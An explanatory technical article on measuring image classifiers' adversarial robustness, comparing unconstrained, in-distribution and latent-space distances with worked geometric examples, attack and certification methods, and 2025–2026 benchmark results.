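# In-distribution, latent-space and unconstrained measures of a classifier's adversarial robustness

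## Classifiers, adversarial perturbations and the data manifold

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as one of ten digits for a photograph of a house number. Its adversarial robustness at an input is the length of the smallest change that alters the label. For neural networks that classify images, this length is often so small that a change too faint for a person to notice can change a correct label to a wrong one. The problem remains after more than a decade of work. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes today's networks as "still nowhere near as robust as human vision".

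The size of the smallest change that alters a classifier's output depends on which changes are allowed. Unconstrained robustness allows any change to the input. In-distribution robustness allows only changes that end at another input which a model of the data could produce, and latent-space robustness measures the change in the hidden variables from which that model generates inputs. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) reports all three for the same networks and finds that the first two can differ greatly. One possible explanation is that the network responds to directions in which real data never vary, but assessing this requires some geometry.

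### Regions and boundaries

An input is a vector x of m numbers. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, an image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so m is 3,072. A classifier f assigns one of K labels to every vector of this length, even random static, because it has no label for "not a picture". The classifier therefore divides the m-dimensional input space into K regions, one per label, and the surfaces where regions meet form its decision boundary.

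An adversarial perturbation is a small vector v that carries x across the boundary, so that f(x + v) differs from f(x), although x + v has the same true class as x. The sum x + v is an adversarial example. The three robustness measures require the classifier's answer to change, but they don't require the true class to stay the same. Fawzi and colleagues point out a practical advantage of this, which is that one can measure robustness on machine-generated images without knowing their correct labels. The drawback is that the shortest permitted change may turn a picture of a 5 into a picture of a 6. The classifier should then change its answer, but the measure still records the distance.

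### How long is a change?

Most work measures the length of v with one of two norms. The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, √(v1² + … + vm²). The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any coordinate.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified the l-infinity limit by the way computers store pictures. An image with 8 bits per colour value discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not change its output when every coordinate moves by less than that. The usual l-infinity limit for CIFAR-10 is looser, at 8/255. Changing all 3,072 coordinates by exactly 8/255 gives a perturbation with an l2 length of about 1.74. Changing one colour value from 0 to 1 gives an l2 length of only 1, but the change is more than 30 times the l-infinity limit.

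Neither norm closely matches what people see. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, call the l-infinity norm reasonable but arbitrary, since it gives the same size to a change in one corner pixel and an equal change to every pixel. The choice of norm also affects which classifier is rated more robust. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, proved that for two classes on concentric spheres, the best boundary under l-infinity differs from the best one under l2, and gets closer to the inner sphere in l2 distance as the dimension grows. Fawzi and colleagues' definitions allow any norm on the input, but their measurements use l2 for both the input and the hidden variables.

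Benchmarks usually report robust accuracy instead. The tester fixes a limit on perturbation size, such as 8/255, and counts the test images that the classifier labels correctly and that no perturbation within the limit can push to a wrong label. Testers can't search every perturbation, so in practice they count the correctly labeled images on which a set of attacks all failed. Salvatore and colleagues note that this can overstate the true robust accuracy but not understate it. Robust accuracy measures how many inputs survive at one radius, whereas the three measures in Fawzi and colleagues' comparison give the radius at which each input fails.

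### The data manifold

Real images occupy very little of the space that contains them. In *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a thought experiment in which pixel values drawn at random practically never produce an image that a person would accept as natural. Yet small changes, such as shifting the light a little or turning the object, lead from any natural image to others. These two observations motivate the manifold hypothesis, which is that the data lie on or near a smooth surface, the data manifold, whose dimension d is much smaller than the dimension m of the input space. A curve is a manifold of dimension 1, and a sheet is a manifold of dimension 2. Informally, d is the number of independent ways in which an input can vary and remain plausible.

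Estimates of d for images are very low. Salvatore and colleagues obtained about 20 for each CIFAR-10 class with a method based on distances between neighbouring images, and about 10 with one based on how variance spreads over directions. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 numbers per image, they again found about 20. A single value of d is a simplification. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) estimated the dimension separately for each class in three collections of small greyscale images and found marked differences between classes. The data may also lie near a surface rather than exactly on it, in which case being "on the manifold" is a matter of degree.

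A smooth manifold has d independent tangent directions at each point, and a very short step along any of them stays on the surface. The other m − d directions are perpendicular to it. Any small change is the sum of a tangent part and a perpendicular part, and an off-manifold direction leads away from the surface. On a curved manifold, a long enough tangent step also leaves the surface, so a path that stays within the data is generally curved.

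The number m − d is the codimension. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell treat it as a key source of adversarial examples, because a larger codimension means more directions in which a classifier can go wrong without mislabelling real data. With d = 20 and m = 3,072, the codimension is 3,052. A change in a random direction has, on average, only about 0.7% of its squared length in the tangent directions, so almost any arbitrary change to an image moves it off the manifold.

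### Generators as models of the data

Nobody has a formula for the manifold of natural images, so researchers substitute a generator, a function g that takes a latent vector z of d numbers and returns an input g(z) of m numbers. To produce a random image, they draw z from a fixed distribution called the prior and apply g. The prior is usually a standard Gaussian, in which each coordinate is independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The latent vector belongs to the model of the data and is unrelated to the classifier's hidden layers. Fawzi and colleagues used generators with 100 latent numbers, well above the estimates of about 20 for the dimension of the data themselves. Using d for both dimensions therefore assumes that the generator fits the data.

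Several kinds of generator appear in this literature.

- A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains g against a second network whose task is to distinguish generated inputs from real ones.
- A variational autoencoder trains an encoder from inputs to latent vectors together with a decoder back to inputs, and the decoder then serves as g.
- A class-conditional generator uses a different function for each class, so that changing z should vary the picture without changing what it depicts.
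- A normalizing flow is an invertible g whose latent vector has as many coordinates as the input.
- A diffusion model starts from Gaussian noise and removes the noise in many small steps, either at the full size of the image or in a smaller compressed space.

The range of a generator is the set of all inputs it can produce, however unlikely. A GAN with few latent dimensions has a low-dimensional range that can be used as a proxy for the data manifold. The range of a normalizing flow is the entire input space, so using it as the manifold would leave no off-manifold directions. Even a low-dimensional range can differ from the manifold. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues show that a decoder may reconstruct every real input perfectly and still map unused parts of the latent space to points outside the data manifold.

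Composing f and g gives f(g(z)), a classifier of latent vectors. It divides the latent space into regions, one for each label, just as f divides the input space. The Gaussian probability of each latent region equals the share of generated data that f assigns to that label.

### How the question arose

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest l2 change that would move an image to a chosen wrong label. For every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. On one small network for handwritten digits, changes averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero, whereas random noise of 0.3 per pixel, about five times as strong, caused errors on only 5% of the images, so the direction of a change evidently mattered far more than its size. They suggested that the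 misclassified points form "pockets" so improbable that a test set never contains them, but did not explain why networks have them.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler cause. A linear classifier adds up its m inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by ε times m times the average magnitude of the weights, which can be large even when ε is small. Tanay and Griffin replied that the original sum also grows with m, so the relative effect stays the same. They enlarged handwritten digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, and the perturbations that fooled a linear classifier became no harder to see.

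Their own explanation was that a boundary may separate the classes well on the data manifold but extend beyond it, where it can tilt until it lies close to the data. If it tilts along a direction in which the data hardly vary, accuracy does not suffer. This is a version of what Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, call the "off-manifold" conjecture, that adversarial examples lie away from the data manifold. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, gave evidence for it by showing that, under a generative model of the training images, adversarial examples fell mainly in regions of low probability, whichever attack or network they came from. Their defence moved a suspect image back towards the training distribution before classifying it. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) observes that defences of this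 kind have performed poorly against later attacks, although this does not refute the geometric explanation behind them.

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) challenged the conjecture more directly, using a task whose data manifold is known exactly. The two classes are concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The trained network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, but a search confined to the spheres did find mistakes. On the inner sphere, they were on average only 0.18 from a random starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. So a nearly perfect classifier can have errors on the data manifold close to almost every input. However, a sphere in 500 dimensions has 499 tangent directions and one perpendicular direction, whereas image data has far more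 perpendicular directions than tangent ones. The experiment therefore shows that the conjecture does not hold universally, but provides little evidence about photographs.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, found adversarial examples both on and off the data manifold. On synthetic letters, where they knew the manifold, the valid letter nearest to an ordinary adversarial example was almost always the original image, so the perturbation had left the manifold nearly at a right angle. Searching through latent vectors instead also produced on-manifold adversarial examples, which are misclassified inputs that lie on the manifold and keep their true class, but these were significantly harder to find. In contrast, *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that on-manifold attacks succeeded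 more often than off-manifold ones, on manifolds that could only be approximated.

Fawzi and colleagues' experiments bear on the same dispute, although their main aim was to prove limits that hold for every classifier. For each of two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house numbers), they trained a GAN and several classifiers, then reported each classifier's error rate and its latent-space, in-distribution and unconstrained robustness. They could therefore compare distances instead of asking a yes-or-no question about where adversarial examples lie.

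The cause is still disputed. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) found that the mean squared perturbation needed to fool a classifier fell about fifteenfold on one dataset as image resolution rose from 64 to 400. It leaves open whether high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real data or the networks themselves are responsible.

### A line in the plane

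Fawzi and colleagues illustrate their setting with data on a circle in the plane. A straight line is even simpler, and we can calculate all three measures exactly for it.

A simple example uses a plane with horizontal coordinate x1 and vertical coordinate x2. The latent vector is a single number z with a standard Gaussian prior, and the generator is g(z) = (3z, 0). Every generated point therefore lies on the horizontal axis. The points are densest around the origin, and about two thirds of them fall between −3 and 3. Here d = 1 and m = 2. The tangent direction is horizontal, and the perpendicular, off-manifold direction is vertical. One unit of z corresponds to three units of distance in the plane.

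The classifier labels a point "positive" when x1 + 10·x2 is above zero and "negative" when it is below. Its decision boundary is a straight line through the origin with slope −1/10. The boundary crosses the data line there at a small angle, so it lies just above the data on the left and just below them on the right.

Suppose the true classes are the left and right halves of the data line. The classifier is correct on all data away from the crossing point, because x2 is zero on the line and the sum reduces to x1. The large weight on x2 doesn't affect any answer on real data, so no amount of test data from the line could reveal it. This is close to the simplest example of Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary.

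The generator produces the input (3, 0) from z = 1. This input is on the positive side of the boundary, which passes just below it. If the input can move anywhere in the plane, it can reach the boundary by moving almost straight down, but if it must stay on the data line, it has to move left to the origin. Decreasing z from 1 moves the input along that same path, with the change measured in the latent vector's units.

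## Unconstrained robustness: the shortest change of any kind

Unconstrained robustness is the length of the shortest vector that changes the classifier's answer when added to the input:

r_unc(x) = min ‖r‖ such that f(x + r) ≠ f(x).

Here r can be any vector with as many coordinates as x. Robustness is then the distance from x to the decision boundary, and most research on adversarial examples uses this definition.

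In the example of the line in the plane, the classifier computes the score x1 + 10·x2, which equals 3 at the input (3, 0). The score falls fastest in the direction opposite to its weights (1, 10), at a rate of √(1² + 10²) = √101 per unit of distance. In that direction it reaches zero at the point (2.97, −0.30), after a distance of 3/√101, so r_unc is about 0.30. (Strictly, the change has to be slightly longer, because the label changes only beyond the boundary.) Under the l-infinity norm, the shortest change lowers each coordinate by 3/11, or about 0.27.

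### Distances and budgets

Researchers report unconstrained robustness either as a distance for each input, usually averaged, or as accuracy under a fixed budget, which is the robust accuracy of the standard benchmarks. The two can rank classifiers differently. Suppose that two classifiers label the same five inputs correctly, with these invented distances to the boundary:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
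|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Input 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Input 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Input 4 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Input 5 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Mean distance | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 | 40% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy, budget 1.0 | 40% | 0% |

A has the larger mean distance because two of its inputs lie very far from the boundary. B has much higher robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5 and much lower robust accuracy at 1.0. Plotting robust accuracy against budget would show all of this, since the curve contains the whole distribution of distances.

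Real classifiers can also change rank as the perturbation budget changes. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, compared small CIFAR-10 networks from four robust training methods. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs that an attack has already perturbed, had the lowest error of the four at an l-infinity budget of 1/255 (38%) and the highest at 8/255 (92%). Yet of 22 robustness papers they checked from three major conferences, 12 gave results for only one budget.

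In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found the same instability in larger models. When they varied the l2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 defended classifiers moved by at least five places in the ranking. The ranking also depended on the norm. The model that ranked first over the whole l-infinity curve came 16th under l2.

Benchmark distances also differ from r_unc in two ways. First, they measure the distance to the nearest wrong answer, which is zero for an input the classifier already gets wrong, while r_unc measures the distance to the nearest change of answer, which is positive even for that input. Second, benchmarks usually require the changed input to be a valid image, with every colour value between 0 and 1. r_unc has no such limit, so for a correctly classified image it can be smaller than the benchmark distance but never larger.

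### Estimating the distance

For a linear classifier with two labels, r_unc under l2 is the score divided by the length of its gradient (the vector of the score's slopes along each input coordinate), as in 3/√101. With more labels, each rival to the winning label has a margin, which is the winning label's score minus the rival's. r_unc is then the smallest ratio of a margin to the length of its gradient. The rival with the second-highest score may not have the nearest boundary. For example, a rival with a margin of 2 and a gradient of length 1 has its boundary 2 away, while a rival with a margin of 3 and a gradient of length 6 has its boundary only 0.5 away.

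For a neural network, the same ratio is a first-order estimate because it assumes the slope at x stays the same all the way to the boundary. The estimate is good when the boundary is close and the score is nearly linear up to it. Otherwise it can be too low or too high. For example, if the input is a single number, x = 3, and the score is x² − 1, then the score is 8 and its slope is 6. The estimate is therefore 1.33, but the boundary is at x = 1, a distance of 2. Overestimates can be far larger. The score tanh(5x) is almost flat at x = 1, so the estimate there is about 1,100, although the boundary is only 1 away.

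Gradient masking, in which the gradient at an input is flat or misleading and no longer points towards nearby errors, is a known problem in evaluating defences. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) examines this effect. One sign of it is a large drop in accuracy when the tester switches to a stronger attack, which should not happen if the classifier is robust.

### Searching for the shortest change

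*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes an algorithm that repeats the first-order estimate until the classifier's answer changes. At each step, it computes the margin and gradient for every rival label at the current input, picks the rival whose boundary appears closest, and moves the input to where that boundary would be if the scores were linear. One step is enough for a linear classifier. For the score x² − 1, the input moves from 3 to 1.67, then to 1.13 and 1.01, approaching the boundary at 1. Because the steps can stop just short of the boundary, the algorithm lengthens the total change by 2% to push the input across.

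On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's changes averaged 2.3% of the length of the image vector, compared with 2.4% for the optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues. The fast gradient sign method, a single step of equal size in every coordinate, needed 12%. The comparison put it at a disadvantage, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one step size for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, and measured the result in l2. DeepFool took about a second per image and the optimisation method more than 50, but DeepFool always moves towards the boundary that appears nearest at the current step, so it is not guaranteed to find the nearest one overall.

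Other attacks start with a limit, ε, on the length of the change. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) states the general problem as finding the change within that limit that most alters the network's output. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to attempt this.

1. Start at x, or at a random point within distance ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss, a measure of how wrong its output is, with respect to the input.
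3. Take a small step that increases the loss.
4. If the result is more than ε from x, project it back to the closest allowed point. Under l-infinity this means clipping each coordinate's change to between −ε and ε.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps.

A single run shows only whether the attack succeeded within ε. To estimate r_unc, the tester can repeat the attack with different budgets to find the smallest one that works. At the input (3, 0), a budget of 0.25 would fail and 0.5 would succeed, and repeatedly halving the interval between them would approach 0.30. Scionis and colleagues built a version of the attack that does this search in one run, by shrinking the budget after each success and enlarging it after each failure.

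### Bounds from above and below

The length of any change that alters the classifier's answer is an upper bound on r_unc. A failed attack gives no lower bound, because the attack may have missed a shorter change that works. Such search errors can also distort comparisons with the other two measures.

The practical remedy is to run many attacks and keep the shortest successful change for each input. *AttackBench* (2024) scored 20 attacks by how close each came to the best result from all 20 combined. AutoAttack, the usual choice for benchmarks, combines two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes, an attack that looks for the nearest boundary, and one that uses random search instead of gradients. On an ImageNet model trained for l-infinity robustness, AutoAttack left 20.3% of images correctly classified at an l2 budget of 3.0, and a larger ensemble by Scionis and colleagues reduced this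 to 15.5%. This difference was unusually large. Under l-infinity, where researchers have tested attacks most, AutoAttack was slightly stronger than the larger ensemble on average at the standard budgets.

Certification bounds r_unc from below by proving that no change shorter than a certain length can alter the answer. A simple certificate replaces the slope at x with the steepest slope anywhere nearby. For the score x² − 1, the slope never exceeds 8 within a distance of 1 from x = 3. The score there is 8, so it can't reach zero within a distance of less than 1, and r_unc is at least 1. The true value is 2, so the certificate is correct but loose. In deep networks the steepest slope is hard to calculate, and easily computed upper limits on it, such as the product of a limit for each layer, often give radii too small to be useful.

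Randomised smoothing avoids the calculation by changing the classifier. The new classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the input and returns the original network's most common label. If a share p of the noisy copies gets that label, and p is above one half, no change shorter than σ·Φ⁻¹(p) in l2 can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. With σ = 0.3, about 84% of noisy copies of (3, 0) keep the positive label, and the formula gives 0.3 × 0.99, which is again about 0.30. The bound is exact here because the classifier is linear. In practice the tester estimates p from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. It applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network.

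### What the distance leaves out

A ball of radius r_unc around x contains no boundary, but r_unc doesn't measure how many directions lead to a boundary just outside the ball. For a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, a random straight line through x typically meets the boundary at a distance of more than 50 r_unc. This is why a network can tolerate strong random noise and still fail under a small, well-chosen change.

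r_unc also doesn't show whether the changed input could ever occur. The point (2.97, −0.30) lies off the data line, and the generator in the example can't produce it. Image classifiers also give confident answers to impossible inputs. Salvatore and colleagues started from random static and followed the gradient of a standard CIFAR-10 network until it gave a chosen class more than 90% probability. The results still looked like noise. The same network labelled 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly, but it labelled none correctly under attack at 8/255. A small r_unc means that a region with a different label is close, but that region may contain nothing a person would recognise.

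A large r_unc can also be misleading. A classifier that gives every input the same label has no decision boundary, so its r_unc is infinite. For a less extreme example, suppose the true class changes at x1 = 0 on the data line, but a classifier labels every input with x1 above −2 "positive". At (3, 0) its r_unc is 5, although the nearest data of the other class is only 3 away. The extra distance comes from mislabeling the inputs between −2 and 0.

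Robust accuracy doesn't reliably catch this error, because it assumes that every input within the budget has the same true class as the original. With a budget of 4, (3, 0) can be changed to (−1, 0), whose true class is negative, but the classifier would be scored as correct for still calling it positive. The clean error rate would reveal this classifier's error, since about a quarter of the data fall between −2 and 0, but it would not reveal mistakes in regions where test data are rare.

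Jacobsen and colleagues called this failure excessive invariance, because the classifier ignores changes that alter what the input is. Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2020 that it affects robust networks. They altered images so that people saw a different class, while keeping the changes small enough that certified networks' predictions provably stay the same. At such a budget, higher robust accuracy can mean worse classification. Keeping the budget below the distance at which true classes begin to change avoids this problem, but that distance varies from image to image, and measuring it requires human judgement.

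In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched the inputs of an image generator for 1,008 pictures, each of which made two robust ImageNet classifiers from a set of four confidently disagree. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time on the pictures made with it, but the design largely guarantees that average, since exactly one of the two classifiers can match any given choice. Another 17 robust models gave more informative results because they weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Robust training had therefore not put these models' boundaries where people put theirs, though the experiment doesn't show whether the models were too sensitive or not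 sensitive enough.

### Benchmark results in 2025 and 2026

RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at one budget for each dataset and norm. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists the leading results as of July 2026:

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
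| CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and images the same size as CIFAR-10's. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these records stood through 2025 and the first half of 2026. The record-holding models are less accurate on ordinary images than the best non-robust models, which, according to Bunzel, reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on ImageNet.

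All four leaders use the method in *MeanSparse* (2024), which suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. Its developers also designed an attack to get around that suppression, and on a small CIFAR-10 network it lowered accuracy further than ordinary PGD, although much of the method's benefit remained. A tailored attack might therefore lower the leaders' accuracy below their AutoAttack scores. More general attacks can also miss failures. In tests by Reznik and colleagues on 1,000 ImageNet images, a robust ResNet-101 kept 46.5% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD at 4/255, but 42.2% under AutoAttack.

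The CIFAR-10 result under l2 is the closest of the four to the distances in Fawzi and colleagues' comparison. The leading model still classified 87.28% of images correctly under attacks with a budget of 0.5, so its median distance to a wrong answer is above 0.5 unless AutoAttack missed a great many shorter changes. The score does not show how far above 0.5 the median is.

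## In-distribution robustness: the shortest change that stays within the data

In the example of the line in the plane, the changed input that sets r_unc, (2.97, −0.30), is one that the generator can never produce. In-distribution robustness excludes such inputs. For an input x = g(z), Fawzi and colleagues define it as

r_in(x) = min ‖g(z + r) − x‖ such that f(g(z + r)) ≠ f(x).

Here r is a change to the latent vector z. It can have any size, so z + r can be any latent vector, and r_in is the distance from x to the nearest generator output that the classifier labels differently. This distance is measured in the input space, not by the length of r, so r_in is in the same units as r_unc.

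Every generator output in the example has the form (3z, 0) and a score of 3z. The nearest outputs to (3, 0) with a different label lie just past the origin, so r_in is 3, about ten times r_unc. If the classifier's weight on x2 rises from 10 to 100, the boundary tilts closer to the data line and r_unc falls to 0.03, but r_in is still 3. The classifier affects r_in only through the labels it gives to generator outputs, so two classifiers that agree on those labels have the same r_in.

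The definition restricts only the end point of the change, not the path to it. On the circle that Fawzi and colleagues use as an illustration, g(z) = (cos 2πz, sin 2πz), two opposite points are 2 apart in a straight line but 3.14 apart along the circle, and r_in uses the straight-line distance. If the data manifold folds back on itself, two points can be close in input space but far apart along the manifold.

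### A change of answer or an error?

Like r_unc, this definition counts every change of answer, even a correct one. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in the literature by what they compare the classifier's new answer with. Fawzi and colleagues compare it with the old answer, which Diochnos and colleagues call "prediction change". Other researchers compare it with the truth. For changes that stay within the data, this gives three versions of r_in:

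- Change of answer, as in Fawzi and colleagues: the distance to the nearest output that gets a different answer from x.
- Any error, as in Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*: the distance to the nearest output that the classifier labels wrongly.
- Error with the class kept, as in Stutz and colleagues: the distance to the nearest output that the classifier labels wrongly and that has the same true class as x.

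Only Fawzi and colleagues define their version as a distance. Zhang and colleagues define theirs as the share of inputs that have an error within a budget ε. Stutz and colleagues define the adversarial example itself as a misclassified input whose original class is still the most probable, and their experiments limit the change in the latent vector instead of the image.

A perfect classifier has a finite change-of-answer distance, because the search can cross a true class boundary and reach an input that correctly gets a different label. The other two distances are infinite, because there are no errors to find. The classifier in the line example is perfect on the data, so its three distances at (3, 0) are 3, infinity and infinity. The table compares this classifier with the one from the previous section that labels everything with x1 above −2 "positive", although the true class changes at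 0.

| Classifier and input | Change of answer | Any error | Error with the class kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect on the data, at (3, 0) | 3 | infinite | infinite |
| Boundary at −2, at (3, 0) | 5 | 3 | infinite |
| Boundary at −2, at (−3, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Boundary at −2, at (−1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the nearest error is just left of the origin, where the true class is negative but the classifier still outputs "positive". It doesn't count as an error with the class kept, because the true class differs from that of the starting input. The last row starts from an input that the classifier misclassifies, so both error distances are zero.

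With more than two classes, a search can also turn a picture of a 5 into a picture of a 6 that the classifier labels as a 3. The classifier's answer has changed and is wrong, but the picture no longer shows a 5, so Stutz and colleagues would reject it as an adversarial example.

A classifier can appear much more robust when judged by the change needed to alter its answer than by the change needed to cause an error. Diochnos and colleagues give an example in which inputs are strings of random bits, distance is the number of bits flipped, and a rule answers "yes" only if certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule checks 4 bits and the learned rule checks 100. About half of those 100 bits are 0 in a typical input, so changing the learned rule's answer takes about 50 flips on average. Causing an error takes at most 5, because it is enough to make the true answer "yes" while the learned rule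 still answers "no".

Zhang and colleagues note that the definitions agree if the original answer is correct and small changes never alter the true class. The second assumption is less safe for r_in than for r_unc, because the shortest in-distribution change is at least as long as the shortest unconstrained one and must lead to another plausible input, which may well belong to another class.

The error-based versions require the true class of the changed input, which is why *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) calls the any-error definition typically impossible to measure. Zhang and colleagues and Stutz and colleagues both avoid this problem by using class-conditional generators. If x is a 5, they search only the outputs of the generator for 5s and assume each one is a 5. Under that assumption, the any-error distance and the class-kept distance are the same. The two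 distances differ if the generator for 5s sometimes produces a 6.

### Class separation and errors on the data

For a perfect classifier, the change-of-answer distance equals the distance from x to the nearest possible input of another class. This distance is a property of the data, so better training can't increase it. For a real classifier, r_in is smaller than this distance if there are errors close to x, and larger if the classifier fails to change its answer when the class changes, as in the second row of the table. So r_in depends on both the separation of the classes and the classifier's mistakes on possible inputs, and separating the two effects requires knowing the distance between the classes.

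The concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues have radii of 1 and 1.3, so every point on the inner sphere is exactly 0.3 from the outer one. A perfect classifier's r_in there is 0.3. Their trained network had errors only 0.18 away on average, so at a typical point its errors limit r_in more than the distance between the classes does.

The search behind this figure was simple because the data manifold has a formula. Gilmer and colleagues ran projected gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps and rescaled the input to its original length after each step. This returned the input to its own sphere, so its true class did not change. They stopped at the first misclassification, so the nearest one may be closer than 0.18.

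With fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors. At 100 dimensions, the errors were about 0.7 away, roughly four times as far as at 500. Gilmer and colleagues also proved that errors on a high-dimensional sphere can't be both common and distant. If a share μ of the points on a sphere in n dimensions are errors, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most roughly Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. The distance is greatest when the errors form a single cap around one pole. But nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator, so even a cap containing a small share of the points has to extend almost to the equator. In 500 dimensions, the limit is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.21 for one in a million, so reducing the error rate ten-thousandfold only roughly doubles the limit. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on varying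 amounts of data, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the distances came close to this limit.

A simpler network shows how a classifier can be almost always right and still have errors nearby. It rotates the input, then computes a score as a weighted sum of the 500 squared coordinates. It is correct everywhere only if each weight lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million test points, and its estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰, yet 325 of its 500 weights were outside that range. The effects of the wrong weights average out on a random point, but the network can misclassify an input that is large in a few badly weighted coordinates.

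These errors can be avoided. When the simpler network received fresh points throughout training, all 500 weights ended in the correct range. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell describe the spheres as under-sampled. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a different method produces a near-perfect classifier from a modest amount of data. The method links training points that are less than a threshold just above √2 apart. Two random points are about 1.41 apart on the inner sphere and about 1.84 apart on the outer sphere, so the inner points form one connected group and the outer points remain isolated.

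It is also unclear how much of this applies to images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) restates the sphere result and cautions that real images are not spread uniformly over a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues' check on handwritten digits supports the caution. They constructed a hypothetical error set that contained 1% of the digits and lay an average of 6.59 from a digit, whereas a trained network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away. The geometry of the digits would thus allow errors about five times as far away as the network's. However, neither distance is restricted to errors that are possible digits, so the comparison is more informative about r_unc than about r_in.

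### Searching through a generator

Image generators have no equivalent of rescaling to a sphere. Zhang and colleagues state the problem as finding a latent vector z that makes the classifier mislabel G(z, y), the generator's output for class y, while keeping G(z, y) within a distance ε of x. Projected gradient descent can't just shorten a change that exceeds ε, because the search changes z but the limit applies to the image. The latent vectors whose images lie within ε of x form a region that has no formula and may be in several separate pieces, and finding the nearest point in it is itself a hard optimisation problem.

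Zhang and colleagues therefore drop the limit and add the distance to the objective. They look for the z that minimises

‖G(z, y) − x‖ + λ · L(f(G(z, y)), y),

where L is a loss that falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong answer, and the weight λ sets how much a wrong answer is worth in distance. Afterwards they count only the errors whose images are within ε of x.

The line example shows why λ matters. Let L equal the score while the score is positive, and zero once the answer has changed. For an output (3z′, 0) between the origin and the starting point, the objective is 3(1 − z′) + 3λz′. This is smallest at z′ = 1 when λ is below 1, so the search stays where it started. If λ is above 1, the minimum is at z′ = 0, on the boundary, and the search finds the correct distance of 3. If the loss keeps falling past the boundary, too large a λ can move the image further than necessary. The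 right λ differs between images, so Zhang and colleagues search for it. They start at 1, then lower λ after a success and raise it after a failure, for five rounds of up to 10,000 optimisation steps each.

The search also needs a good starting point, because a random latent vector usually produces an image far from x and the optimiser may never get close. For generated handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues first ran a separate optimisation to find a latent vector whose image was as close to x as possible. For generated colour images from ten ImageNet classes, this often failed to get within a small ε of x, so they started from the latent vector that had produced x.

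That second remedy works only for generated images, since a photograph has no known latent vector. With the first remedy, the optimiser failed to recover the colour images even though each was an exact output of the generator. A search that struggles to find x can also miss errors near x, so there may be errors within ε even when it finds none. As with r_unc, the search can therefore give an upper bound on r_in but not a lower bound.

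Fawzi and colleagues instead computed all their distances with DeepFool. When applied to f(g(z)), DeepFool searches for a small change in the latent vector, which may not be the one that changes the image least. Both teams found that r_in was well above r_unc in trained networks, and errors in the search may account for part of that gap.

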